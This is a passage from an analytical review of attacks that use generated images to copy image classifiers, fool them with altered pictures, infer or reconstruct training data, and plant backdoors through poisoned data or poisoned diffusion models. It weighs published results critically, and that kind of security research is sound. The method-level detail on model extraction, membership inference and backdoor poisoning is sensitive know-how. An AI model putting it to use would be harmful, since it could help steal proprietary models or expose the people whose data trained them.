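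A person could also write a prompt by describing the satellite picture. To imitate that, Zhuang and colleagues gave a vision-language model the real picture and the class name and asked for a prompt. The resulting copy scored 55.2% on EuroSAT. The prompts were sensible, but the target didn't always classify the resulting pictures correctly. It classified only 8.8% of the pictures made from "an aerial view of a residential area" as residential, compared with 71.0% of those made from Stealix's unreadable equivalent.

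The weakest part of the comparison is the choice of photographs for *Knockoff Nets*. Zhuang and colleagues queried the satellite classifier with CIFAR-10 pictures, and the CIFAR-10 classifier with satellite pictures. An attacker who wanted to copy a satellite classifier would instead use other satellite pictures, which are easy to get. The target's own training pictures gave a 95.6% copy. An attacker can't expect to have those, but a few thousand similar pictures would probably do much better than 65.9%.

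Few researchers have tested that kind of attacker. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorted them by the data the attacker had. Attacks using pictures of the right subject from a different source were the least developed group, even though they may be the most practical. If they are, generated pictures matter most when real ones of the right kind are hard to collect but the generator can produce them, which may not be common.

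DFME scores low for a separate reason, which is also relevant to the older data-free attacks. It depends on tiny changes to its pictures, but ordinary image files store colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can erase those changes. Without rounding, and with soft labels, DFME made an 87.4% copy of the CIFAR-10 target from 20 million queries, about as good as the one in the paper that introduced the method. Rounding cut that to 76.4%, and hard labels cut it to 23.7%. On EuroSAT, DFME reached only 19.0% even with soft labels and no rounding. DFME is therefore a much smaller threat to a service that accepts normal image files and returns one label than its published results suggest.

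### Beating the target's own training data

On PASCAL VOC, Stealix's generated pictures made a better copy than the target's own training set did (40.0% against 34.6%), because the training set is small. It has 1,464 pictures, about 73 per class, so an attacker who had all of them would run out after about 73 queries per class. Stealix can keep making new pictures until it has used all 500 queries per class.

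The target reached 82.7% with the same 73 pictures per class because it started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The copy apparently had no such pretraining. Networks of this kind are free to download, so a real attacker would surely start from one, and the 40.0% may understate what they could achieve.

*Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) reports a similar reversal on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training pictures each. With large query budgets, substitutes trained on a steady supply of new generated pictures worked better for transfer attacks than substitutes trained on the full training sets. This can happen even if the generated pictures are no better than the real ones, as long as the attacker can keep making more after the real ones run out.

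### A private dataset and two medical ones

All four targets so far were models the researchers trained themselves on public data. Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a content filter that sorts pictures into "safe" and "not safe for work". It is one of the most downloaded image classifiers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but its training data are private.

After 1,000 queries, the copy scored 73.0% on 200 test pictures, compared with 92.0% for the filter. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as "effectively replicating the victim model", which somewhat overstates the result. Random guessing would score 50%, so the copy made up 23 of the 42 points between guessing and the filter. With 200 test pictures, the 73.0% could also be off by about six points either way.

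Prompting with class names failed completely here because the generator didn't produce the unsafe pictures, and the resulting copy scored 50.0%. DA-Fusion, which also learns from a real picture, reached 62.3%. This target is unusual because the attacker needs pictures that a company hosting an image generator has its own reasons to block, which wouldn't be a problem for someone copying a bird classifier.

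The two medical datasets are a harder test, since the generator has learned little about either subject. PatchCamelyon contains microscope pictures of tissue, labelled as tumour or benign. RetinaMNIST contains pictures of retinas, graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. The attacks again had 500 queries per class.

| Method | PatchCamelyon | RetinaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 91.2% | 61.7% |
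| Copy from the target's own training pictures | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |
| Class names (Real Guidance) | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures (*Knockoff Nets*) | 50.0% | 56.1% |

On the tissue pictures, where guessing gives 50%, refining the prompts gained less than half a percentage point over class names. That makes sense, because no wording will make a generator draw something it never learned. The small budget also partly explains the result, since even the target's own pictures gave only 76.3%.

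The retina result looks alarming at first, because the copy reaches 94% of the target's accuracy. But a copy made with pictures of frogs and lorries reaches 91%. One possible reason is that a few grades account for most of the test pictures, so a copy can score well by favouring those grades. Either way, the 58.0% is hardly evidence that the generated retinas were any use. (The generator had trouble making anything that looked like a retina at all.)

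An attacker might do better with real pictures. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) report that they successfully copied classifiers for gallbladder cancer and COVID-19 using public datasets and a limited number of queries, without access to the original training data. For a hospital supplier, public image collections therefore look like a more pressing concern than image generators, at least until generators get better at producing medical images.

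### Detectors and models that write text

An object detector finds each object in a picture and draws a box around it. The boxes make the target's answers more valuable to an attacker, because a prompt for "a dog on a sofa" more or less supplies the labels but not the dog's position in the picture.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *SODM*, copied a detector with pictures from Stable Diffusion, an open-weights image generator. They assumed the attacker didn't know which classes the detector covered. The attacker sent it assorted pictures from the internet, noted which objects it identified with confidence, then had ChatGPT write prompts for those objects. This is a simple way to work around missing class names if the detector returns names that the generator can turn into pictures.

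Detectors are usually scored from 0 to 1, with a predicted box counted as correct if it overlaps the true box by a set amount. When the required overlap was half, the copy scored 0.716 and the target 0.769, which gives the paper's headline figure of 93% of the target's score. On the overall score, which also includes stricter overlap requirements, the copy scored 0.429 and the target 0.537, or 80%. Given this larger gap, the copy seems to have learned to identify objects better than to locate their edges.

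Zhang and colleagues used 8,993 queries. *Knockoff Nets*, with public photographs and 35,780 queries, scored only 0.073 overall, and a method designed for detectors scored 0.376 with 12,000 queries. These are good results for generated pictures, but the researchers had again trained the target model themselves, and its twenty classes were everyday things that Stable Diffusion draws well. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on a more specialised detector, such as one for cracks in turbine blades.

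Models that answer in sentences can also give answers with too little variety to train a good copy. The target in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) writes reports on medical images. It tended to give the attacker short, repetitive reports that mentioned no disease, which were of little use for training. Small, calculated changes to the pictures produced better reports, which a second model then enriched. When the attacker used random noise as the starting point for the pictures, the copy did worse than the public model it was built from.

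### Attacks on live services

No known published study reports copying a live commercial service with pictures from an image generator, though one may exist. Shi and colleagues got their pictures from hosted generators, but they attacked only models trained on public datasets for research. The content filter that Zhuang and colleagues copied is a real product, but it is downloadable.

The nearest case is *DaST* (2020), an attack that used a generating network trained from scratch. Its target was a web service on Microsoft's Azure platform, but the model behind it was the example digit reader from an Azure tutorial, which was only 91.93% accurate on one of the easiest tasks in the field. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) sent computer-drawn grids to commercial vision-language models, including versions of GPT and Claude. These models cut a picture into small squares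 before processing it, and they have trouble detecting grid lines that coincide with the edges of those squares. By varying the size of the grid and watching for drops in accuracy, Hu and colleagues worked out the size of the squares and how the service resizes pictures. They obtained confidential information about a live product, but this was far short of a working copy.

Researchers have copied live services fairly easily with existing pictures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, attacked four recognition services on Azure and the AI platform Clarifai. They first had their substitute model learn general features from unlabelled pictures, then queried the service only about the pictures on which the substitute was most uncertain. With 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16, their substitute reached 95.1% agreement with Clarifai's filter for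 unsafe pictures.

The comparison with the 73.0% copy of the Hugging Face filter is imperfect, because the filters differ and one figure measures agreement while the other measures accuracy. Still, Zhao and colleagues used fewer than twice as many queries and got a far better copy, from a company that charged for queries. The company's price of $1.20 per thousand queries was typical of the image services they surveyed in 2023, which charged between $1 and $1.50, so the price of queries gave none of them much protection.

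The missing experiments don't show that live services are immune to generated pictures, because researchers seldom test live services with any kind of picture. Oliynyk and colleagues give several reasons for this. Copying a company's model can harm its intellectual property even when the purpose is scientific. The model may change during the experiment, the service may limit queries, and researchers often can't measure the copy's accuracy on the original task because they don't know exactly what the task was. As a result, 45 of the 47 papers in their review tested attacks on CIFAR-10 or on two collections of tiny grey pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Oliynyk and colleagues still recommend testing new attacks on real services, since an actual attacker would face those conditions.

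## Using generated images to fool models or expose their training data

A copy of a model too poor to sell can still be useful for other attacks. For example, someone who wants a content filter to pass one particular picture doesn't need a copy that handles every other picture correctly.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues make the broadest claim of this kind in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025). They argue that an attacker can use one set of images from a public generator for model extraction, membership inference and model inversion, and get results comparable to those of an attacker who has the target's own training data. Shi and colleagues make a similar claim about extraction and transfer attacks. The evidence for transfer attacks is good, but the evidence for membership inference and model inversion, the two attacks on training data, is much weaker than Ye and colleagues suggest.

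### Why a picture that fools the copy often fools the target

To prepare a transfer attack, the attacker takes a picture that the target classifies correctly and looks for a small change that will fool the substitute. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, S for the substitute and L for a measure of how wrong the substitute's answer is. The attacker wants the change δ that makes

L(S(x + δ), y)

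as large as possible, while no colour value changes by more than a limit ε.

Shi and colleagues set ε at 8/255, so each colour value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people rarely notice. The attacker can calculate a suitable change from the substitute's parameters.

The changed picture will often fool the target too, even though the two models may have different designs and different training pictures. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared the decision boundaries of different models and found them close together in every direction they examined, so a change that carries a picture well past the substitute's boundary will often carry it past the target's as well. They also found about 25 independent directions in which a small change could fool a model, and two models shared a significant fraction of these.

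According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the same altered image can fool different models because of patterns in their training data. Some patterns in photographs help predict the right label but are so faint that a tiny change can destroy or fake them. The fine texture of an animal's fur might be one. Two models trained on similar photographs are likely to rely on the same faint patterns, so faking one such pattern can fool both models.

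If that is right, generated pictures may not work well. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found errors in the fine texture of generated pictures, and a substitute trained on those pictures might learn faint patterns that photographs don't contain. Changes based on such patterns would fool the substitute but not the target.

Transfer has other limits. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes earlier work in which success rates changed when two models swapped roles as substitute and target. The similarity of the models' boundaries can't fully explain that change, because it stays the same when the roles are swapped. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites experiments in which pictures altered to fool ordinary models didn't fool models that had trained on altered pictures. The success rates below are for ordinary classifiers, so they don't apply to targets trained this way.

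### What the success rates depend on

Shi and colleagues report in their abstract that their transfer attack succeeded 98.68% of the time. This was the best result from three ways of altering the pictures, on CIFAR-10 with soft labels and 150,000 queries, counting any wrong answer as a success. With hard labels and everything else the same, the attack succeeded 70.79% of the time.

Shao, Meng and colleagues had already tried this in 2023, using Stable Diffusion for transfer attacks in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*. The table compares the two studies on CIFAR-10, with the pictures altered in the same way. The 150,000-query rows come from Shi and colleagues, and the 500,000-query rows come from Shao and colleagues.

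| Queries | Labels | Success, any wrong answer | Success, a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Soft | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 150,000 | Hard | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| 500,000 | Soft | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| 500,000 | Hard | 90.7% | 70.1% |

Even the lowest of these rates would worry the owner of a content filter, because an attacker who fails with one picture can usually try another. The studies differ on how much returning only hard labels helps the owner. Without scores, one attack's rate fell by 28 percentage points and the other's by less than three. Shao and colleagues used more than three times as many queries, which may have made up for some of the missing information.

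They also found that class names alone made poor prompts. Many of the resulting pictures were drawings, landscapes or text, and for some CIFAR-100 classes the target model gave the intended label to fewer than 10% of the pictures. So they selected pictures whose label stayed the same after they added a little noise, and had Stable Diffusion make many variations of them. Against a CIFAR-100 classifier, the success rate was 60.9% with pictures made from class names, 65.5% with the selected pictures alone, and 97.6% with the variations, so most of the gain came from variety.

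The 97.6% figure needs a caveat about how much the pictures were changed. Under the limit that Shi and colleagues used, the total change to a 32-by-32 picture (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can't exceed √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, if colour values run from 0 to 1. In the 2023 study, the average change was about 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 4 on CIFAR-100. If both studies used the same scale, the average change on CIFAR-100 was more than twice the later study's limit. Shi and colleagues also complain about relaxed limits.

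Their own figures also have problems. Making a model give one particular wrong answer is normally much harder than making it give any wrong answer, yet their two hard-label success rates are almost identical. The soft-label results on CIFAR-100 are stranger. All six success rates for their attack are exactly one percentage point higher than the corresponding CIFAR-10 rates (99.68% against 98.68%, for example). The same is true of all six rates for DFME and five of the six for another rival attack. Separate experiments on different datasets would hardly ever produce that pattern. It may be a mistake in preparing the table, but the CIFAR-100 figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

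Shi and colleagues conclude that more accurate copies make better transfer attacks. As they raised the query budget from 10,000 to 200,000, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy rose from 84.2% to 87.8%, and the attack success rate rose from 68.8% to 99.3%. (The 99.3% presumably comes from soft labels, since it would otherwise be hard to reconcile with 70.8% at 150,000 queries.) But in another of their experiments, which measured pre-training on generated pictures before any queries, the success rate peaked within the first five passes and then fell, while accuracy kept rising. The owner of a target model therefore can't assume that an inaccurate copy is harmless.

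### An argument that assumes its conclusion

Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that pre-training on generated pictures reduces the number of queries a transfer attack needs. They define transferability as

T = P(the target is wrong | the substitute is wrong),

where both models look at the same altered picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability T, the attacker needs 1/T attempts on average for one success. They compare T_syn, for a substitute pre-trained on generated pictures, with T_real, for one without that pre-training. Since T_real ≤ T_syn, they say, it follows that 1/T_syn ≤ 1/T_real.

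The algebra is correct, but it assumes T_real ≤ T_syn, which is the claim that needs proof. In support, the paper says that varied pictures tend to give the substitute a "broader" decision boundary, and that attacks transfer better when the two models' boundaries are close. Neither point shows that pre-training brings the boundaries closer.

The argument is also based on the wrong queries. Raising T from 0.7 to 0.99 cuts the average number of attempts per success from about 1.4 to 1.0, a reduction of less than half a query, but the attacker has already used 150,000 queries to train the substitute. The derivation therefore doesn't strengthen the case for generated pictures, which depends on the experiments.

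An attacker may not need generated pictures for this. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack that builds its substitute model on CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. The attack uses simple descriptions of the classes and a public collection of unrelated pictures. It fooled ordinary classifiers up to 99.4% of the time and live services, including Google's image search and versions of Claude and GPT, up to 84% of the time.

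### A small set of pictures and thousands of noisy variants

Ye and colleagues start with very few generated pictures, 250 per class for CIFAR-10. Their attacker knows what the target model's classes mean and sees its scores. The attacker sends the pictures to the target and throws out any that the target doesn't put in the intended class.

A copy trained only on the remaining pictures performs poorly, so the attacker makes noisy variants of them. The attacker adds a little random noise to a picture, checks that the target still gives the same answer, and increases the noise until the answer changes. The attacker then also trains the copy on the variants made before the answer changed. These variants all keep the original picture's label, so the copy learns how much noise it takes to change the target's answer. Finally, the attacker removes outliers, which are pictures whose scores are unusual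 for their class.

The table gives the accuracy of the resulting copies. The last column is for copies trained on random noise that the target had labelled.

| Dataset | Target | Copy, full method | Copy without noisy variants | Copy from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 82.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% |
| Skin cancer | 92.3% | 90.1% | 81.6% | 82.3% |

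On CIFAR-10, the full method comes within about six points of the target, and the copy agrees with it on 83.7% of test pictures. A copy trained on the target's own training pictures reached 85.3%, less than three points better. The noisy variants clearly matter. In the experiment that isolated their effect, they raised accuracy from 67.2% to 80.6%. (The headline run did slightly better, at 82.6%.)

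The skin-cancer result is less impressive than it looks because, without the noisy variants, generated pictures of skin did no better than random noise. The full method beat both by about eight points, but prompting for pictures of melanoma seems to have contributed little by itself. The task has only two classes, which probably makes it easier to copy with bad pictures.

The attack takes more queries than the small number of generated pictures suggests. For CIFAR-10, the attacker made about 6,000 noisy variants per class, and the target had to classify each one. Adding the 250 generated pictures implies about 6,250 queries per class, or 62,500 in all, not counting variants that the attacker discarded. Shi and colleagues needed only 5,000 queries for a copy of similar accuracy. Still, 62,500 queries would cost only about $63 at a dollar per thousand, and Ye and colleagues used a free image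 generator.

A generator might already have been trained on public datasets such as CIFAR-10, so they built a new one, called PET, from frames of ten videos of dogs, cats and birds. Some of the videos came from YouTube, and they recorded the rest themselves. The copy reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement, which they present as evidence that the method works on unseen data.

The generator's training data may well not have included these frames, but it certainly included cats, dogs and birds, which are among the most photographed animals in the world and are all CIFAR-10 classes. PET therefore tests whether the method works on new pictures of familiar subjects, which there was little reason to doubt. A better test would use subjects that are rare in that data, such as the microscope pictures of tissue on which Zhuang and colleagues got poor results.

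### Does filtering bring the pictures closer to the real ones?

Ye and colleagues claim to prove that removing outliers makes the generated pictures more like the target's training pictures. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. Write P for the distribution of the real training pictures and Q for that of the generated ones. The divergence is

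KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) dx.

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q gives low probability to pictures that are common under P. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a range of pictures that occurs under P.

Filtering can cause this. Suppose the filter removes all generated lorries that the target scores as rather car-like. The filtered distribution, Q′, then gives them zero probability. If the real training set contains any appreciable range of such lorries, KL(P‖Q′) is infinite, so by this measure filtering has worsened the match to the real data.

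The published proof misses this because it leaves out an infinite term. It divides the difference between the two divergences into an integral over the removed pictures and another over the kept ones. The integral over the removed pictures includes P log(P/Q) but omits the matching P log(P/Q′), which is infinite because Q′ is zero there. The proof then drops this integral on the grounds that a divergence is never negative, but an integral over only some of the pictures can be negative.

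A weaker claim holds if none of the real pictures lie in the region the filter removes. If the filter removes a share r of the generated pictures, then Q′ = Q/(1 − r) wherever the real pictures are, so the divergence falls by log(1/(1 − r)). The filter removes pictures whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the distances follow a bell curve, that is about 0.3% of the pictures, and removing them would reduce the divergence by about 0.003. The attacker repeats the comparison for several classes, so the total share removed could be somewhat higher, but even removing 5% would reduce the divergence by only about 0.05.

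An infinite divergence can come from a few unusual pictures of lorries, so none of this shows that filtering hurts the attack in practice. But there is little practical evidence that filtering helps. Ye and colleagues show a plot in which the classes look better separated after filtering, but their experiments vary only the number of pictures, the noise, the generator and the prompts, not the filter. And if the target returns only hard labels, every picture the attacker keeps in a class gets the same answer, so there are no outliers to find.

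### Working out which pictures were in the training data

Membership inference matters most when being in the training set is itself sensitive. If a skin-cancer classifier trained only on pictures of patients from one clinic, anyone who can show that a person's picture was in the training set learns that the person went to that clinic.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The attacker doesn't know which examples the target trained on, but does know which ones the substitute trained on. The attacker collects the substitute's scores for those pictures and for pictures held back from its training, trains another model to tell the two groups apart, and then applies that model to the target's scores. Researchers call a substitute used this way a shadow model.

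Ye and colleagues' clearest measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training example than to a randomly chosen one from outside the training set. Random guessing would score 0.5. With one shadow model, the attack scored 0.52 on digits, 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on skin cancer.

The attack's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also much higher with the noisy variants (72.6%) than without them (33.6%). But accuracy depends on how many of the test examples were in the training set and how often the attack answers "yes". The AUC was close to 0.5 in both cases (0.49 and 0.54), so the jump in accuracy probably reflects a change in how often the attack answered "yes" more than any ability to tell training examples from other images.

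For comparison, an attack that used the target's own data scored 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on skin cancer. The two attacks are "comparable" mostly because neither performs well with one shadow model.

With 256 shadow models, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.74, probably partly because the attacker could better account for how easy each picture is to classify. Any decent classifier will be confident about a clear photograph of a cat, whether or not it trained on that photograph, so an attacker with one shadow model can't easily tell an easy picture from a training picture. With hundreds, the attacker can see how confident models usually are about that photograph and judge whether the target model is unusually confident. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and others as showing that an attacker needs many shadow models to get good results with few false alarms.

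The attack's usefulness depends on its rate of false alarms. If the attacker accepts wrongly naming 1% of the pictures that weren't in the training set, an attack with one shadow model finds 3.2% of the real training examples, and one with 256 finds 24.7%. On a mix of 1,000 training pictures and 1,000 others, the better attack names about 247 correctly and 10 wrongly, which is a serious breach of privacy. But if 1,000 training pictures are mixed with 100,000 others, the same attack names 247 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Even with the false alarm rate cut to 0.1%, it names 27 correctly and about 100 wrongly. The attack is most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that the pictures were in the training set.

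So generated pictures can support real membership inference, but this requires training hundreds of models. The evidence is one result on CIFAR-10, whose training pictures are public. The only result for the skin-cancer classifier, where membership would matter more, used one shadow model.

The 2023 study by Shao and colleagues unintentionally shows how these methods can mistake generated pictures for training data. To choose good pictures, they used a membership test that adds a little noise to a picture and checks whether the target's answer stays the same. They call the pictures that pass "member data", but Stable Diffusion made all of them, so almost certainly none was in the target's training set. The test was still useful for finding pictures that suited the target.

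### Reconstructing pictures from the target's answers

For model inversion, Ye and colleagues mainly try to reconstruct particular pictures from the scores the target model assigned to them. They send generated pictures to the target, train a network to reconstruct each picture from its scores, and then test the network on real pictures.

The table gives the average squared error in the reconstructed pictures and the share of them that the target classified correctly. In each cell, the first figure is for training on generated pictures and the second for training on the target's own training pictures.

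| Dataset | Error | Recognised by the target |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.061 / 0.042 | 91.2% / 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.316 / 0.283 | 60.8% / 67.1% |
| Skin cancer | 0.174 / 0.168 | 78.1% / 79.6% |

Generated pictures do nearly as well as real ones here. On PET, the error was 0.054 and the target recognised 69% of the reconstructions. The errors are useful only for comparing methods on the same dataset. A version trained on random noise had an error of 1.201 on the digits, which would be impossible if colour values ran from 0 to 1, so the researchers must have used another scale.

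The more important limit is how little information the attacker gets. The CIFAR-10 target returns ten scores that add up to one, and the attacker wants to recover a picture made of 3,072 numbers from them. The skin-cancer target has two classes, so if its scores add up to one, each answer is effectively a single number. In practice, no method can work out the shape of a particular patient's mole from that number. The network can only produce the kind of image that usually gets such a score, which it learned from the attacker's own generated pictures. A reconstruction may therefore look convincing and show the right class while most of its details are wrong.

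The attacker also has to obtain the scores. In the experiment, the researchers sent the original picture to the target and passed the scores to the attacker. A real attacker who sent the picture would already have it, so the attack matters only if the scores for someone else's picture leak, for example from a log.

If the target returns only hard labels, Ye and colleagues have the attacker aim for a typical picture of each class instead, picking one at random from the generated pictures that the target assigned to that class. They warn that a typical picture of a disease might depict a rare condition, and that someone might identify a patient from it if few people in an area had received treatment. That could happen if the picture carried information about the target's patients, but the image generator made it from a prompt, without access to the target or its training data. The attacker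 learns only that the target classifies such a picture as an example of the disease.

A typical picture of a class can reveal a lot when each class is a person. If a model recognises employees by their faces, a typical picture of the class "employee 417" shows that employee's face. But an image generator can't draw employee 417 from the label alone, so an attacker would need to learn the face from the target model's outputs.

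### Faces, CAPTCHAs and poisoned training data

Reconstruction works much better when the leaked numbers contain more information. A face-recognition system usually stores each person as a template, a long list of numbers describing the face. In *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) trained a network only on generated faces and used it to rebuild real faces from their templates.

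In four examples from their paper, the templates of the original and rebuilt faces had similarities between 0.655 and 0.722. The system's threshold for accepting two faces as the same person was 0.24, which lets through one false match in a thousand. They also showed rebuilt faces to real systems on a screen and found the systems vulnerable. These results are far better evidence of a privacy risk than the class scores. However, the attacker needs stolen templates, and in the four examples also needed full knowledge of the model that made the templates. The generator was StyleGAN, which anyone can download, but it makes random faces instead of following a prompt.

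Generated faces can help both attackers and defenders. *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2023) describes attacks that blend the faces of different people, and reports that blends made with face generators were becoming nearly as effective as those made with older methods. It also describes a competition, which drew 12 entries, to build detectors for blended faces using only synthetic training data.

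The documented solvers of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, got their training pictures from sources other than public image generators. In *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs Based on Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Network* (2020), researchers trained their own network to imitate websites' puzzles, including those of the Chinese social network Weibo. For *CaptchaMind* (2026), researchers wrote programs that produced 2,000 training puzzles for each of eight tasks. A program that draws a puzzle already has its solution, whereas someone who prompted an image generator for a puzzle would have to work the solution out. Special training pictures may matter less in future. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* presents a solver built on a general vision-language model, which can handle many kinds of puzzle.

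Generated images have played a larger part in data poisoning, where an attacker slips harmful examples into someone else's training data. One aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the trained model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) used a diffusion model to make correctly labelled pictures as starting points for such attacks on image classifiers. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) reports planting backdoors in models that recognise the same pedestrian across different cameras, using a diffusion model to add an ordinary object, such as a purple bag, to the training pictures.

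Image generators can also be poisoned. *Nightshade* (2023) needs only a small number of poisoned pictures with captions to make a newly trained generator draw the wrong thing for a given prompt. It assumes that the attacker has an open-weights generator to help prepare the pictures. All these attacks require the attacker to get pictures into someone else's training data, which a customer who can only query a finished model can't do.

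*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes the reverse danger. If someone plants a trigger in a diffusion model and releases its weights, the model's images can carry the trigger into any classifier trained on them. The usual victim would be a developer who wanted extra training images, but an attacker who used the model to copy a bird-identification service could also end up with a backdoor in the copy.

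## The case that the copy owes little to its target

Someone who generates ten thousand pictures of birds from prompts that name the species already has a labelled training set. They could train a bird classifier on it without querying the target bird-identification service. If that classifier were nearly as good as one trained on the service's answers, it would be odd to call the one trained on those answers a stolen copy.

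In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about model extraction in general. They think the threat is often exaggerated, because a good copy requires data like the target's training data, and an attacker who has such data bears much the same costs as the owner did.

### Good data against clever queries

In the main experiment, the attacker holds a random share of the target's own training photographs, has the target label them, and trains a copy on those labels. The CIFAR-10 target was 95.5% accurate. A copy trained on a tenth of the training photographs (5,000) reached 79.2%, and one trained on half reached 92.1%.

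The attacker could then fill up a 50,000-query budget with other pictures, such as house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs or random noise. DFME, which needs far more queries, got 20 million. The extra queries improved results by up to 50%, according to the paper, for an attacker with 1% of the training photographs. An attacker with half of the photographs gained at most 1.4 points.

Choosing the queries well doesn't make up for missing data either. Shafran and colleagues cite research on picking the most useful pictures to label, in which the best methods raise accuracy by as much as 7% with a twentieth of CIFAR-10 and 5% with a tenth. In their own experiment, going from a tenth of the photographs to half raised accuracy by 13 points.

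They also looked into why unrelated pictures help at all. Suppose a classifier's decision boundary is a straight line, and only the middle stretch matters for the task. Any two points on the line are enough to draw all of it. But if the line changes direction outside the middle stretch, an attacker who doesn't know where that stretch begins has to learn the other pieces too. That takes at least six points with one extra piece at each end, and at least ten with two at each end.

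A test of the idea on real models used a target that gave its true answer when its confidence was high and a plausible false one when it was low. Unrelated pictures then helped the copy much less, and sometimes left it worse than a copy made without them. So the earlier gains depended on the target treating unfamiliar pictures in much the same way as familiar ones.

Of their findings, the one about labels most weakens the claim that copying a model is theft. They trained copies on the same real photographs using the target's full scores, its top answers only, or the correct labels from the dataset. All three did about equally well and learned at about the same speed. The target was only a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker could have got elsewhere.

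The paper's cost argument is less convincing. Amazon's labelling service would charge about $2,400 to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, at four cents each. DFME's 20 million queries beat that only if each costs less than $0.00012, which is a fair point against DFME. But an attacker with 3,000 real photographs breaks even at 80 cents per label, and the image services that Zhao and colleagues surveyed charged between $1 and $1.50 per *thousand*. For someone with a pile of unlabelled photographs, such a service is around thirty times cheaper than Amazon's labellers. (Shafran and colleagues themselves accept that there may be no cheaper source of labels for medical data.)

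Unlike an attacker with only unlabelled photographs, an attacker with an image generator gets a label for each picture from the prompt. The generator also supplies pictures roughly like the target's, which matters most on this view, so the target has very little left to contribute.

### Subtracting the no-query score

Shi and colleagues give enough figures to check this for CIFAR-10, because they measured their substitute's accuracy before it had used any of the target's answers. The table shows how much accuracy each further batch of hard labels added. The target's accuracy was 93.9%.

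| Total queries | Accuracy of the substitute | Points added by this batch | Queries per point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | – | – |
| 5,000 | 81.5% | 0.9 | about 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 84.2% | 2.7 | about 1,900 |
| 200,000 | 87.9% | 3.6 | about 52,000 |

The target's answers therefore add less than one percentage point to the accuracy of the headline attack, which uses 5,000 queries. If the owner had refused every query, the attacker would still have had a classifier with 80.6% accuracy. With 200,000 queries, the answers look more useful, since they close a little over half of the accuracy gap between the no-query classifier and the target.

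The second 5,000 answers added three times as much as the first 5,000, which is odd but may be due to ordinary variation between training runs. The paper's text gives a stray figure of 87% for 5,000 queries, which would make the first batch worth more than six points, but that figure doesn't fit with 84.2% after 10,000.

The small gain makes sense if the target's answers mostly repeat what the attacker already knew from the prompts. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) had three CIFAR-10 classifiers label pictures from Stable Diffusion. The classifiers gave the intended label to 88%, 91% and 97% of the pictures. At 91%, about 4,570 of 5,000 answers would match a label the attacker already had, and about 430 would differ.

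The extreme case is ImageSquawk, where Shi and colleagues made only 30 queries for ten classes. The target classifies 92.5% of real photographs correctly. If it agrees with the prompts equally often, about two of the 30 answers will differ from the attacker's own labels, which is too few to copy a classifier from. Yet the paper reports 83.6% with soft labels, ten points more than with hard ones. It is hard to see how 30 sets of scores could produce this result, which needs repeating.

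An independent study with no target model got almost the same scores as Shi and colleagues did before any queries. In *Diversity is Definitely Needed*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could train classifiers entirely on pictures from Stable Diffusion. With the prompt "an image of a" and the class name, their classifier scored 60.5% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% on CIFAR-100. They then varied the style of the pictures and how closely the generator followed the prompt, and pooled everything into a larger set, which raised the scores to 81.0% and 45.6%. Shi and colleagues' scores before any queries were 80.6% and 45.5%.

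So the 5,000-query copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier is better described as an ordinary classifier trained on synthetic pictures, with a small adjustment. The attacker intended to copy the target and queried it, but someone who had never heard of the target could have made nearly the same classifier.

The source of a copy's ability can also be unclear when the attack uses real photographs. In one experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, a copy trained on a target's answers scored 96.7%, while the target itself scored 93.6%. The copy had started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the extra three points presumably came from that earlier training.

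### Where the answers add more

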